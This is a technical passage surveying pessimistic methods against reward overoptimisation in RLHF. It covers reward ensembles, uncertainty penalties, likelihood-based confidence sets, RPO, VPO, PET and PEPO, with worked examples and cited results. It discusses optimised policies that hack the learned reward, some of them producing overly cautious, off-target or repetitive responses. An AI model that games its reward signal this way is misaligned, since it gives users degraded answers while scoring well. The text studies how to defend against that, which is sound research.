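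Suppose the error in each model's score has a variance of 1, of which 0.8 comes from an error that all the models share. The variance between the models is then about 0.2, however many there are. Averaging five models cuts the individual part of the error variance to 0.04 but leaves the shared part at 0.8. The average score therefore has an error variance of 0.84, about four times the estimate based on the models' disagreement.

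The three-option dataset is an extreme case. If option 3 won its only comparison, every model fitted fully within the bounded family gives it a reward of +2. These estimates are identical, so none of the three rules lowers the reward.

Training each model on a random resample of the comparisons helps only partly. About 37% of the resamples leave out option 3's comparison, and models trained on those resamples keep option 3's reward at its starting value. If that value is 0, the lowest score for option 3 equals option 1's reward, so even worst-case optimisation can at best rank the two options equally. The models would need different starting rewards as well as different data.

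### Uncertainty from last-layer features

A second approach keeps a single reward model and applies the linear formula to its last layer. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) propose this in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. After training, the developer records the network's activations just before the final linear layer and treats them as fixed features. The penalty on a response is then

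k · √( uᵀ(nΣ + λI)⁻¹u ),

where u is the response's activations minus those of a reference, and nΣ comes from the activation differences in the n training pairs, as in pessimistic MLE.

This adds little computation to running the model. With 4,096 features, the matrix has about 17 million entries and takes 67 megabytes at 32-bit precision. The developer inverts it once, then multiplies by the inverse once for each new response. Hahami and colleagues also describe Bayesian versions, which give each response's reward a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ².

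Unlike an ensemble trained on the same data, this method penalises option 3 even though its reward estimate is stable. If each option has its own feature, the formula is the same as before, and the penalty is still large after a single comparison.

The penalty is less reliable when the network has learned poor features, because it measures only uncertainty about how to weight the features and ignores uncertainty about whether they are the right ones. If the last layer contains no information about factual accuracy, a true answer and a false one written in the same style have the same activations, and so the same reward and penalty. If annotators have often compared responses in that style, the penalty is small for both answers.

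### Subtracting the variance or the standard deviation

A developer who has a mean and a variance for each response's reward still has to decide how much to subtract from the mean. Pessimistic MLE subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation σ, while uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a multiple of the variance σ². Hahami and colleagues derive the variance rule by imagining an adversary.

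Let p be the distribution of a response's reward. The adversary may replace it with a worse distribution Q, at a cost of β · KL(Q‖p). The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q‖p) } = −β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

If p is normal, the worst Q is the same normal distribution moved down by some amount t. Moving it costs βt²/(2σ²), so the total is

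μ − t + βt²/(2σ²).

This expression is smallest at t = σ²/β, where it equals μ − σ²/(2β). That is uncertainty-weighted optimisation with λ = 1/(2β). The effective reward approaches the mean as β grows and, for an ensemble, approaches the lowest score as β goes to zero. The formula therefore includes all three ensemble rules, exactly or approximately.

Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's β equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty on the policy, so λ no longer needs tuning. But they do this only for simplicity and acknowledge that the two coefficients have different roles. A developer who lets them differ has to tune their ratio instead.

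A calculation not in the paper gives a better reason for making them equal. Under a KL penalty, the policy weights a response by π₀(a) · exp(r̂(a)/β). If r̂(a) has a normal error with standard deviation σ, the error multiplies this weight by exp(σ²/(2β²)) on average. Subtracting σ²/(2β) from the estimate cancels that factor. At β = 0.1, the factor is 1.65 for σ = 0.1 and about 270,000 for σ = 0.5. The correction is right only on average, so when σ is large, most responses get too little weight and a few get far too much.

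The derivation doesn't by itself justify pessimism, because the minus sign comes from assuming an adversary. Hahami and colleagues also give a Bayesian argument with no adversary, and it leads to μ + σ²/(2β), which raises the reward of uncertain responses.

For the three-option data, a normal prior of variance 10 on each reward, with option 1 fixed at 0, gives estimates of −1.00 and 1.63 for options 2 and 3. A normal approximation around these estimates has standard deviations of 0.071 and 2.05. The table compares the variance penalty with a standard-deviation penalty of 1.64σ, which is subtracted from the estimate to give a one-sided 95% lower limit.

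| Rule | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | −1.00 | 1.63 | option 3 |
| μ − 1.64σ | 0 | −1.12 | −1.74 | option 1 |
| μ − σ²/(2β), β = 10 | 0 | −1.00 | 1.42 | option 3 |
| μ − σ²/(2β), β = 1 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.48 | option 1 |
| μ − σ²/(2β), β = 0.1 | 0 | −1.03 | −19.5 | option 1 |

The standard-deviation penalty is 29 times as large for option 3 as for option 2, while the variance penalty is about 830 times as large. At β = 0.1, the two penalties are equal when σ is 0.33, and the variance penalty is larger above that value and smaller below it. For a response with σ = 0.1, the variance penalty is 0.05, or half a standard deviation. The true reward then has a 31% probability of being below the lowered estimate, so that estimate isn't a 95% lower limit, and the proof behind pessimistic MLE doesn't apply.

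The normal approximation can also be very inaccurate for an ensemble. In the ten-model example, the exact effective reward at β = 0.1 is −0.84, but μ̂ − σ̂²/(2β) is −6.6, far below the lowest score of −1. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation for small ensembles, because estimating the shape of the distribution more precisely would take more models. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five models. They report no experiments, so we don't know whether setting λ to 1/(2β) works better than tuning it.

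### Choosing among sampled responses

Best-of-N sampling is a convenient test of these penalties, because a developer can change the penalty without retraining the policy. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use a penalty based on how unfamiliar a response is. They train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the activations of one layer of the reward model. Its training data are ordinary responses from the policy. For a new response they compute

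r̂ − λ · ‖predicted activations − actual activations‖²

and keep the response with the highest value. The predictor should make larger errors on responses unlike its training data. Algorithms for online learning use the same kind of error as a bonus for exploring.

Yu and colleagues sampled up to 512 responses per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model, and scored them with OASST, an open reward model. They trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and also tested it on the harder MATH-500 and on BIG-Bench Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. Since the questions have known answers, accuracy serves as the true reward. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any number of sampled responses N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

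| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty prevents most of the fall in accuracy on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues describe accuracy with the penalty as rising throughout, although at N = 512 it is 1.5 points below its peak. The benefit depends heavily on the penalty's weight. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, accuracy at N = 512 was 71.2% without the penalty, 72.5% with a weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8.

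On the other two benchmarks, the penalty works better without the reward model. This is hard to interpret as pessimism, because a lower confidence bound combines an estimate with its uncertainty. If the uncertainty alone gives better results, the benefit probably comes from selecting typical responses. One of the paper's examples fits this explanation. The reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer lacked the format the prompt required, while the correct answer that moved up to first place had it.

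The predictor is not trained on the preference data, so its error measures how unusual a response is for the policy, not how well comparisons determine the response's reward. In the three-option example, if the policy picked every option equally often, the predictor's error would be about as large for option 3 as for option 1, and the penalty would do little to stop the wrong choice. A chi-squared penalty fails there for the same reason.

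The results also depended on the predictor's target and size. When the predictor had to reproduce the activations of a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model's, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. A larger predictor reproduced the reward model's activations more accurately than the small ones did (a loss of 0.127, compared with 0.242 to 0.281) but selected slightly worse responses. Yu and colleagues think that it also became too good at reproducing unfamiliar activations. A lower training loss is therefore not a reliable way to choose a predictor.

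Yu and colleagues also prove that the penalty helps in a simplified model. The responses are normally distributed feature vectors, and the learned reward is the true reward plus a spurious part that depends on other features. If the spurious part varies as much as the true reward, plain best-of-N gets about 71% of the attainable reward at every N. With a large enough penalty on the other features, the share approaches 100% as N grows. The true reward under plain best-of-N never falls in this model, so the theorem doesn't explain the fall in the experiments.

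Liu and colleagues use comparisons to estimate the uncertainty, which is closer to pessimistic MLE. They fit a linear reward to the 2,048 last-layer features of a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. The data are about 34,000 training pairs from PRISM, a dataset of judgements by 1,500 people in 75 countries. For each response with features φ, they subtract

1.96 · √( φᵀSφ / n ),

where S is the estimated covariance matrix of the reward weights, adjusted for differences in annotators' reliability.

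They sampled 128 answers to each of 805 prompts from a 7-billion-parameter model and used another reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, as the gold model. These are the average gold rewards of the chosen answers:

| N | Best-of-N | Pessimistic best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

Pessimism raises the gold reward by 1% to 2% but barely affects overoptimisation. The gold reward falls by 17% from N = 40 to N = 128 with or without the penalty. Liu and colleagues also added the penalty to three variants of best-of-N that already had another form of regularisation. Across all four methods, the pessimistic version did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, but the paper gives no error bars.

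The penalty may be too small. The multiplier 1.96 suits a single reward chosen in advance, whereas their theorem needs a confidence set for all the weights together. With 2,048 weights, a 95% confidence set requires a multiplier of about 46 under the same normal approximation. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the rule they tested.

The formula also has no reference vector, so the penalties include uncertainty about features that all the answers to a prompt share. Suppose the shared part contributes a variance of 1 to each reward, and the remaining features contribute 0.04 for one answer and 0.25 for another. The penalties are then 2.00 and 2.19, a difference of 0.19. If a reference removed the shared part, the penalties would be 0.39 and 0.98, a difference of 0.59. Subtracting the average features of the N answers would be a simple way to remove it.

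### Information bottlenecks as pessimism

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) claim in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* that another penalty on unusual responses is equivalent to pessimism. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a short, noisy vector and predicts the reward from it. Training favours vectors that predict annotators' choices and penalises any other information in them. This information bottleneck is meant to remove features such as length that do not reflect real preferences.

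During reinforcement learning, they subtract γ times the Mahalanobis distance

√( (h − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − m) )

from the reward. Here h is the response's vector, and m and S are the mean and covariance of the vectors for responses from the starting policy. The distance counts a deviation as large if the starting policy's responses rarely vary in that direction. In contrast to a KL penalty, it allows the policy to change its wording freely as long as the compressed vectors stay typical.

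The experiments used four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders. The table shows the results for Llama2-7B trained with InfoRM and the distance penalty. Each cell gives the percentage of wins, then losses, and the rest are ties.

| Opponent | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case ensemble | 45.5, 16.7 | 51.3, 14.9 |
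| Ordinary reward model with KL penalty | 66.3, 9.6 | 42.8, 16.1 |
| InfoRM with KL penalty | 57.0, 13.0 | 30.0, 24.2 |
| InfoRM with neither penalty | 28.2, 24.2 | 39.2, 16.3 |

InfoRM without the distance penalty already beat the ensemble by 44.0% to 17.7% on helpfulness and 49.1% to 16.3% on harmlessness, so most of the lead comes from the reward model. The penalty helps little on helpfulness prompts but more on harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM alone still showed some reward hacking.

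The claimed equivalence with pessimism assumes a linear reward, fixed features with mean zero, and comparisons between responses drawn independently from the starting policy. The difference between two independent vectors with covariance S has covariance 2S, so the matrix Σ in the pessimistic formula is about 2S. With the starting policy's average vector as the reference, the pessimistic penalty on a response is the Mahalanobis distance times k/√(2n), so the two penalties are the same if γ equals k/√(2n).

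In real data, however, the two responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so they are not independent. Suppose a feature has a variance of 1 over all the starting policy's responses, 0.9 of which comes from differences between prompts. Two responses to the same prompt then have an average squared difference of 0.2 on that feature, not 2. The comparisons contain a tenth of the information that the equivalence assumes, so the pessimistic penalty along that feature should be about 3.2 times as large.

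The responses in the comparisons also have to come from the starting policy. Miao and colleagues trained their starting policies on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, but fitted the reward to Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which contain responses from other models, so the assumption fails in their own experiments. The penalty is too large for kinds of response that are common in Anthropic's data but rare under the starting policy, and too small in the reverse case.

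Their encoder also learns from the same comparisons as the reward, so its features are not fixed in advance. The distance penalty may still work well in practice, but the linear guarantee doesn't apply to it.

### Comparing the penalty with actual errors

A penalty can improve the final score without measuring uncertainty, for example by favouring short or typical responses. To test whether it measures uncertainty, a developer can check whether it predicts the reward model's errors on responses from the optimised policy. Errors on the original data are less informative because optimisation moves the policy towards responses that are rare in that data.

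The test requires new judgements. Suppose a developer collects responses from the optimised policy whose estimated reward is 2 above that of a baseline response, and sorts them into two groups by estimated uncertainty. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that annotators will prefer these responses to the baseline 88% of the time. Suppose the annotators prefer them 86% of the time in the low-uncertainty group and 60% in the high-uncertainty group. Those rates correspond to true advantages of about 1.8 and 0.4, so the estimates are too high by about 0.2 and 1.6. If the average σ is 0.1 and 0.8 respectively, a penalty of about 2σ would correct both. With 200 judgements in the high-uncertainty group, the standard error of the advantage inferred from them is about 0.14, small enough to detect an error of 1.6.

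If both groups had errors of about 1.6, the uncertainty estimate would be useless for choosing between responses, even if subtracting it made the average reward more realistic. The developer should also check whether response length or distance from the starting policy predicts the errors as well as the uncertainty estimate does. If so, a simpler penalty might be enough.

Existing evidence covers only parts of this test. In Liu and colleagues' simulation with three features, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true reward 92% to 94% of the time with 200 comparisons and about 95% of the time with 600. But the simulated data followed their model exactly, and they chose the responses in advance instead of selecting those with the highest estimates.

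Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 label responses from optimised policies as reward hacking if they were overly cautious, off-target or repetitive. These responses had much larger Mahalanobis distances than normal ones. The share of responses that were statistical outliers also rose sharply late in training with an ordinary reward model. Both results support using the distance as a warning sign, although GPT-4 looked only for known kinds of failure. Miao and colleagues did not see the same outliers in the features of an ordinary reward model, which is a reason to test last-layer penalties before relying on them.

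If the developer trains a policy against the lowered reward after a successful test, they need to repeat the test on responses from the new policy. That policy will favour responses whose reward is too high and whose penalty is too small, and these may have been rare in the first test.

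## Training against the worst plausible reward

The penalties in the last section depend on an estimate of uncertainty, which is unreliable for a neural network. Another form of pessimism needs no such estimate. It takes every reward function that fits the annotators' verdicts almost as well as the best-fitting one, finds each policy's lowest value under those functions, and chooses the policy for which that value is highest. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) proved a guarantee for this approach that does not require linear rewards. Later papers turned the approach into objectives that developers can use for training.

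### A confidence set based on the likelihood

The algorithm of Zhan and colleagues, called FREEHAND, fits r̂ by maximum likelihood within a chosen family and then keeps the set

R = { r in the family : L(r) ≤ L(r̂) + ζ }.

Here L is the total cross-entropy loss and ζ is a tolerance. The algorithm returns the policy π that maximises

min over r in R of { E_π[r] − E_ref[r] },

where the second average is over responses from a reference policy. Subtracting it serves the same purpose as the reference vector in pessimistic MLE.

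Take the three-option data in which option 3 won its only comparison, with r(1) at 0 and the other rewards between −2 and 2. The best fit puts option 3 at 2. Lowering it to 0 raises the total loss by only 0.57, and lowering it all the way to −2 raises the loss by 2. Lowering option 2 by just 0.14 also raises the loss by 2, because it conflicts with a thousand verdicts. With option 1 as the reference, the lowest rewards in the set are:

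| Tolerance ζ | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | −1.06 | 0.63 | option 3 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.10 | −0.74 | option 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −1.14 | −2.00 | option 1 |
| 18.7 | 0 | −1.45 | −2.00 | option 1 |

The last row uses a theoretical tolerance, derived below. The ellipsoid with the theoretical k gave −1.67 for option 2 and −19.3 for option 3. The likelihood set has tighter limits because it follows the actual shape of the loss and excludes rewards outside the family.

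It also works for this dataset when the rewards have no bound. The estimate for option 3 is then infinite, so an ellipsoid centred on it is useless. But the set still contains every r(3) for which log(1 + exp(−r(3))) is at most ζ. Once ζ exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), some of these values are below 0, so the policy picks option 1.

### The size of the reward family

The tolerance has to be large enough for the set to contain the true reward. Suppose one wrong reward function is chosen before anyone sees the verdicts. The probability it gives to all the recorded verdicts, divided by the probability the true reward gives them, averages exactly 1. By Markov's inequality, this ratio exceeds 20 at most 5% of the time, so with probability at least 95%, the wrong function's total loss is at most log 20, or 3.0, below that of the true reward. For M wrong functions at once, a tolerance of log(M/δ) is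 enough with probability at least 1 − δ.

A family of reward functions with continuous parameters has infinitely many members, so Zhan and colleagues count brackets instead. A bracket gives a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each verdict, for every pair of responses. In an ε-bracket, the gaps between the limits for the two verdicts add up to at most ε. The bracketing number is the smallest number of ε-brackets needed so that the predicted probabilities of each reward function in the family all lie inside at least one bracket.

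With a single pair and a reward gap between −2 and 2, the win probability lies between 0.12 and 0.88. A bracket with ε = 0.1 covers an interval of width 0.05, because ε is split equally between the two verdicts, so 16 brackets are enough. For linear rewards with d features, the logarithm of the bracketing number is at most of order d·log(LB/ε), where LB is the bound on the reward. Doubling the number of features roughly doubles this logarithm, while doubling the bound barely changes it.

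The theorem sets ζ to a constant times log(M/δ), where M is now the bracketing number at ε = 1/n. It doesn't specify the constant, but the proof works with ζ = 1 + log(M/δ). The three-option data have two reward gaps, and covering each takes about 1,525 brackets at n = 1,001, so M is about 2.3 million and ζ is 18.7 at δ = 0.05.

### Coverage and the reward bound

Zhan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy's true value falls short of any target policy's by at most

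C · κ · √( c · log(M/δ) / n ),

where c is an unspecified constant. The coverage coefficient C looks for the candidate reward that most understates the target policy's advantage over the reference, relative to the candidate's root-mean-square error on the compared pairs. If the reference is option 2, C is about 1 when the target is option 1 and about 32 when it is option 3. For linear rewards, C is never larger than the coverage coefficient of pessimistic MLE, and the theorem then recovers the guarantee of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithmic factors.

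The reward bound affects the guarantee through κ, the 1/γ of the earlier sections, which converts errors in win probability into errors in reward. The algorithm does not use κ. Raising the reward bound from 2 to 6 widens the ellipsoid's interval for option 2 by a factor of 43 but barely changes the likelihood interval, because ζ grows only logarithmically with the bound.

Their lower bounds also show that data can cover each part of a response separately and still be insufficient. Suppose a response has two parts, each of type A or B. One possible reward gives 1 for each A and 0 for each B, and the other does the reverse. If annotators only ever compare AB with BA, both responses are worth 1 under either reward, so annotators are equally likely to prefer either one. No amount of this data can distinguish the two rewards and settle whether to train for AA or BB, even though both types appear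 in both positions. For a language model, coverage therefore has to be judged on whole responses unless the reward has more structure.

### Replacing the constraint with a penalty

Finding the policy with the best worst case is computationally hard in general. In an appendix, Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the likelihood constraint with a penalty, which gives

max over π of min over r of { α · ( E_π[r] − E_ref[r] ) + L(r) }.

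A reward that fits the comparisons badly now has a high loss, so it can attain the minimum only if it lowers the policy's value by enough to compensate. A larger α gives more pessimism. Developers can represent π and r with two neural networks, training π to maximise the objective and r to minimise it. Each training step needs one response from the policy, one from the reference and one recorded comparison.

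The penalty isn't quite equivalent to the constraint, because a single α applies to every policy. Suppose the data determine a policy's value with standard error σ. Near the best fit, a reward that lowers this value by Δ raises the loss by about Δ²/(2σ²). The constraint therefore allows a drop of σ·√(2ζ), while the penalised version subtracts ασ²/2. So a fixed-weight penalty penalises variance, as uncertainty-weighted optimisation does, whereas the constraint penalises standard deviation.

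The guarantee is weaker with a fixed weight because the developer does not know the coverage of the best policy when choosing α. The bounds in the papers below grow with C² + 1 instead of C, which is a factor of 101 instead of 10 at C = 10.

### Pessimism as an imitation loss

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, remove the second network. (They are a different team from the Liu, Lu and Sun of earlier sections.) They add a KL penalty to the objective and call the reference a baseline policy, π_base:

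max over π of min over r of { α · ( E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β · KL(π‖π₀) ) + L(r) }.

Four steps turn this into a loss for the policy alone:

1. Swap the order, so that the minimum over r comes first. This leaves the solution unchanged if the reward family is compact and convex, as a bounded linear family is.
2. Solve for the policy. For a fixed r, the best policy is the closed form π_r(a) = π₀(a)·exp(r(a)/β)/Z, and its KL-penalised reward is β·log Z. What remains is the minimum over r of α·(β·log Z − E_base[r]) + L(r).
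3. Write the reward in terms of its policy, r(a) = β·log(π_r(a)/π₀(a)) + β·log Z. The two log Z terms cancel.
4. Drop the term in π₀, which does not depend on the policy in training.

The result is

min over π of { αβ · E_base[−log π(a)] + L(β·log(π/π₀)) }.

The first term is an imitation loss, the same as in supervised fine-tuning on responses from π_base. The second is the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss. Liu and colleagues call the method Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO).

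A calculation not in the paper shows how the imitation loss limits the effect of a lucky win. If there is one prompt and every option has its own reward, setting the derivative of the step-2 objective to zero gives

π(a) = π_base(a) + (wins of a − predicted wins of a) / α.

An option that has been compared only once can have at most 1 more win than predicted, so that comparison can raise the option's probability by at most 1/α above the baseline.

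Liu and colleagues average the loss over the n comparisons instead of summing it, so their weight η is α/n. The table applies RPO to the three-option data after the lucky win, with a uniform starting policy and β = 0.1. The baseline is the distribution of preferred responses, as in their experiments.

| Weight η | α | Probability of option 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO) | 0 | approaches 100% |
| 0.0005 | 0.5 | 89% |
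| 0.005 | 5 | 11% |
| 0.05 | 50 | 1.3% |

Their theorem gives a much smaller weight, with η at about 0.0003 on these data for a reward range of 4, and the policy then picks option 3 almost every time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its bound on the loss at this sample size is about 350, and no policy can lose more than 4.

### Regularised preference optimisation in practice

In real data, most prompts have only one comparison. Liu and colleagues illustrate this case with three responses a, b and c, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and one comparison, in which a beat b. The DPO loss is lowest whenever b has zero probability, so a policy that picks a and c equally often minimises it. The RPO loss is lowest when the policy always picks a.

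This prevents the policy from moving to c, which nobody compared. It does not help in the 38% of cases where the annotator prefers b, because the baseline is then b itself and RPO always picks b. With one comparison per prompt, imitating the winners protects against responses missing from the data but not against worse responses that won by chance, unless the model has learned from other prompts what makes a response good.

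The experiments used two 7-billion-parameter chat models, one based on Mistral and the other on Gemma. Liu and colleagues trained the Mistral model on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with about 60,000 prompts, and the Gemma model on a mixture of about 7,000 comparisons. GPT-4 judged 150 pairs of responses for each model. MT-Bench scores answers from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval 2.0 measures the win rate against GPT-4, here adjusted for length.

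| Base model | RPO wins against DPO | MT-Bench, DPO then RPO | AlpacaEval, DPO then RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 56.0% | 7.28, 7.38 | 21.2%, 23.3% |
| Gemma | 54.0% | 7.69, 7.92 | 15.4%, 15.5% |

All the differences favour RPO, but they are small. With 150 judgements, the standard error of a win rate is about 4 percentage points, so neither direct comparison is conclusive. Liu and colleagues also found that DPO steadily lowered the probability of the preferred responses during training, and that this probability stayed notably higher under RPO. They treat the fall as a sign of overoptimisation. But RPO's imitation loss directly trains the policy to give these responses a high probability, so one would expect this result even if the policy had become no better.

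The trained method also differs from the one in the theorem. It uses η = 0.005, tuned on held-out data, instead of the value from the formula. The first step of the derivation requires a convex family of rewards, and the rewards that a fixed neural network can represent generally don't form one.

### Value-incentivized preference optimisation

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, reach almost the same loss from the opposite direction. Some online algorithms deliberately fit a reward that is too high, so that the policy tries uncertain options. Cen and colleagues apply this idea to comparisons and reverse its sign for offline data. Let J*(r) be the highest KL-penalised reward that any policy could obtain if r were true. Their method, VPO, minimises

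L(r) − s · α · J*(r),

with s = 1 online and s = −1 offline.

Adding 5 to every reward would raise J*(r) by 5 without changing the preference loss, so offline VPO could keep lowering all the rewards without limit. To prevent this, VPO requires the average reward under a fixed calibration policy, π_cal, to be zero. J*(r) then equals −β times the average of log(π_r/π₀) over responses from π_cal. Offline VPO therefore has the same loss as RPO, with π_cal as the baseline. Online VPO gives the J*(r) term the opposite sign, which pushes the policy away from π_cal.

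The imitation term also equals β·α times the forward KL divergence KL(π_cal‖π), up to a constant. Forward KL alone protected poorly against rare responses in the earlier example. Here it acts while the reward is being fitted, so it can lower a reward estimate based on a single comparison while barely changing an estimate based on a thousand.

Cen and colleagues' guarantees assume linear rewards but cover both online and offline learning, while Liu and colleagues' allow more general rewards but cover only offline learning. Both need the data to cover the policy used for comparison. Cen and colleagues report better results on summarisation and on ARC-Challenge, a set of reasoning questions, but the language models they trained are neural networks, whereas their theory assumes linear rewards.

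### Dropping the KL penalty

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, argue that a KL penalty is unnecessary once the reward is pessimistic, and that it excludes good policies far from the starting one. Their method, PET, keeps a separate reward model and minimises

α · ( E_π(r)[r] − E_ref[r] ) + L(r),

where π(r) is best-of-n sampling from a base model, with r as the score. Choosing by any other score could not give a higher average r, so nobody has to train an opposing policy. PET starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats these steps:

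1. For a batch of prompts, draw n responses each and find the one that the current reward model scores highest.
2. Change the reward model to lower the scores of these responses relative to those of the reference policy's responses, while still fitting the recorded comparisons.

The developer then trains a policy on the finished reward. Xu and colleagues tested this on TL;DR summaries with 1-billion-parameter models and n = 64. They trained the policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. A 32-billion-parameter language model compared each summary with one written by a person.

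| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic (PET) | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic (PET) | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward leads to collapse, while training on the pessimistic reward does not. This is good evidence that PET removes some of the worst errors in the reward model. The evidence that PET is better than a KL penalty is much weaker, since 40.8% is hardly different from 40.2%. In the judge's direct comparisons with each baseline, the unpenalised PET policy's summaries won between 50.1% and 72.0% of the time.

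The advantage was clearer on IMDB, where the task is to continue a film review with positive sentiment. The model that labelled the data also scored the results, so the true reward was known. PET with PPO reached 98.3%, compared with 95.0% for DPO, 93.5% for RPO, 92.8% for χPO (the chi-squared method) and 91.8% for PPO with a KL penalty. On the summaries, DPO won 38.8% of comparisons with the human versions and RPO won 34.0%, whereas Liu and colleagues found RPO ahead of DPO.

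PET also improved best-of-n sampling. Its win rate was between 36.6% and 39.2% for n from 16 to 128, while the ordinary reward's rose from 28.4% to 34.2%. The ordinary reward's win rate was still rising at n = 128, so these runs do not show that PET prevents a decline.

The theorem behind PET covers best-of-n policies, not policies trained with PPO. It assumes bounded rewards and requires the data to cover the best-of-n policy used for comparison. Best-of-64 sampling can produce a KL divergence of at most log 64 − 63/64, or about 3.2, while the unpenalised PPO policy reached 114. PPO therefore produced responses far from those whose rewards PET had lowered. Xu and colleagues set the pessimism weight to 0.1, following the DPO paper, instead of using the theorem's formula.

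Ties in the learned reward may be a problem even for best-of-n policies. On the three-option data, with option 1 as the reference, PET lowers r(3) as long as the policy prefers option 3. Once r(3) equals r(1), lowering it further no longer reduces the policy's value and only makes the fit worse. If n is large enough for the policy to almost always find the best option, the objective is therefore lowest at this tie for any α above 0.5. A policy that maximises this reward could pick option 3 every time and have a suboptimality of 1. The theorem seems to need a rule for breaking such ties. RPO avoids this problem because its KL term makes the best policy unique.

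### General preference models

The same approach does not require the Bradley-Terry model. A general preference model gives the probability that one option beats another for each pair, without having to derive it from rewards. It can therefore represent the earlier case in which a beats both b and c but maximum likelihood ranks b first. One can keep every preference model that fits the verdicts almost as well as the best and choose the policy with the highest worst-case win rate across these models. Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) develop pessimistic algorithms for this setting, P3O and PRPO, in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*. Xu and colleagues cite the paper as an example of the adversarial training that PET builds on.

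Dropping the reward makes coverage harder to achieve. After option 3's lucky win, a tolerance of ζ = 2 allows its win probability against option 1 to be as low as exp(−2), or 14%. Its win probability against option 2 could be anything from 0 to 1, because nobody compared the two and no rewards link them through option 1. If the preference model treats every pair separately, the data have to cover pairs of responses, not just good responses.

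### Direct preference optimisation without the data distribution

RPO needs a baseline policy that the data cover well, and χPO assumes that the compared responses come from the starting policy. Developers often cannot meet these conditions. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from GPT-4 and other models whose probabilities are not public. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proposes PEPO, a method that needs neither condition.

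It divides the comparisons into separate subsets and trains one policy on each, maximising the sum of

log σ( β·log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − β·log(π(b)/π₀(b)) + λ )

over the comparisons in which a beat b. This is the DPO objective except for λ, a positive shift that lets the policy fit each verdict with a smaller reward gap. In theory, λ is larger for more uncertain comparisons. PEPO then gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest one that any of the policies gives it, after an adjustment that puts their implied rewards on the same level.

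Separate subsets help with rare comparisons. Suppose PEPO divides the three-option data in half and λ is 0. Only one half contains option 3's lucky win, and the policy trained on that half gives option 3 by far the highest implied reward. The other half has no comparisons involving option 3, so the policy trained on it gives options 1, 2 and 3 implied rewards of about 0.5, −0.5 and 0. Taking the lowest value for each option puts option 1 ahead of option 3 by about 0.5. An ensemble trained on all the data would always have put option 3 first.

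As with Iterative Data Smoothing, this works only because option 1's reward rose above its starting value. If options 1 and 2 were equally good, all three options would end up with equal rewards. Dividing the data also makes each policy less accurate, since it is trained on only a share of the comparisons. Barla and colleagues find that the best number of policies is the smallest that still guarantees pessimism.

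PEPO can't add up the lowest probabilities over all possible texts, so it draws a response from one of the policies and either accepts or rejects it. The chance of acceptance is the lowest probability any policy gives the response, divided by the probability from the policy that produced it. Suppose two policies give a response probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01. If the first policy produces it, PEPO accepts it 2% of the time, ignoring the level adjustment. PEPO needs more draws when the policies disagree more, so Barla and colleagues also offer an approximation that combines the policies one token at a time.

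Their guarantee requires the data to cover only the policy used for comparison, but it applies to a finite table with a separate entry for every prompt and response. In the experiments, they trained small sets of added weights on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion, and they report consistent improvements over DPO. They tuned λ rather than using it as a measure of uncertainty. Changing it made little difference over the range they tried, and the number of policies mattered more. The level adjustment is another gap between theory and practice, because it uses responses to the same prompt from the other subsets, and a new prompt has none.
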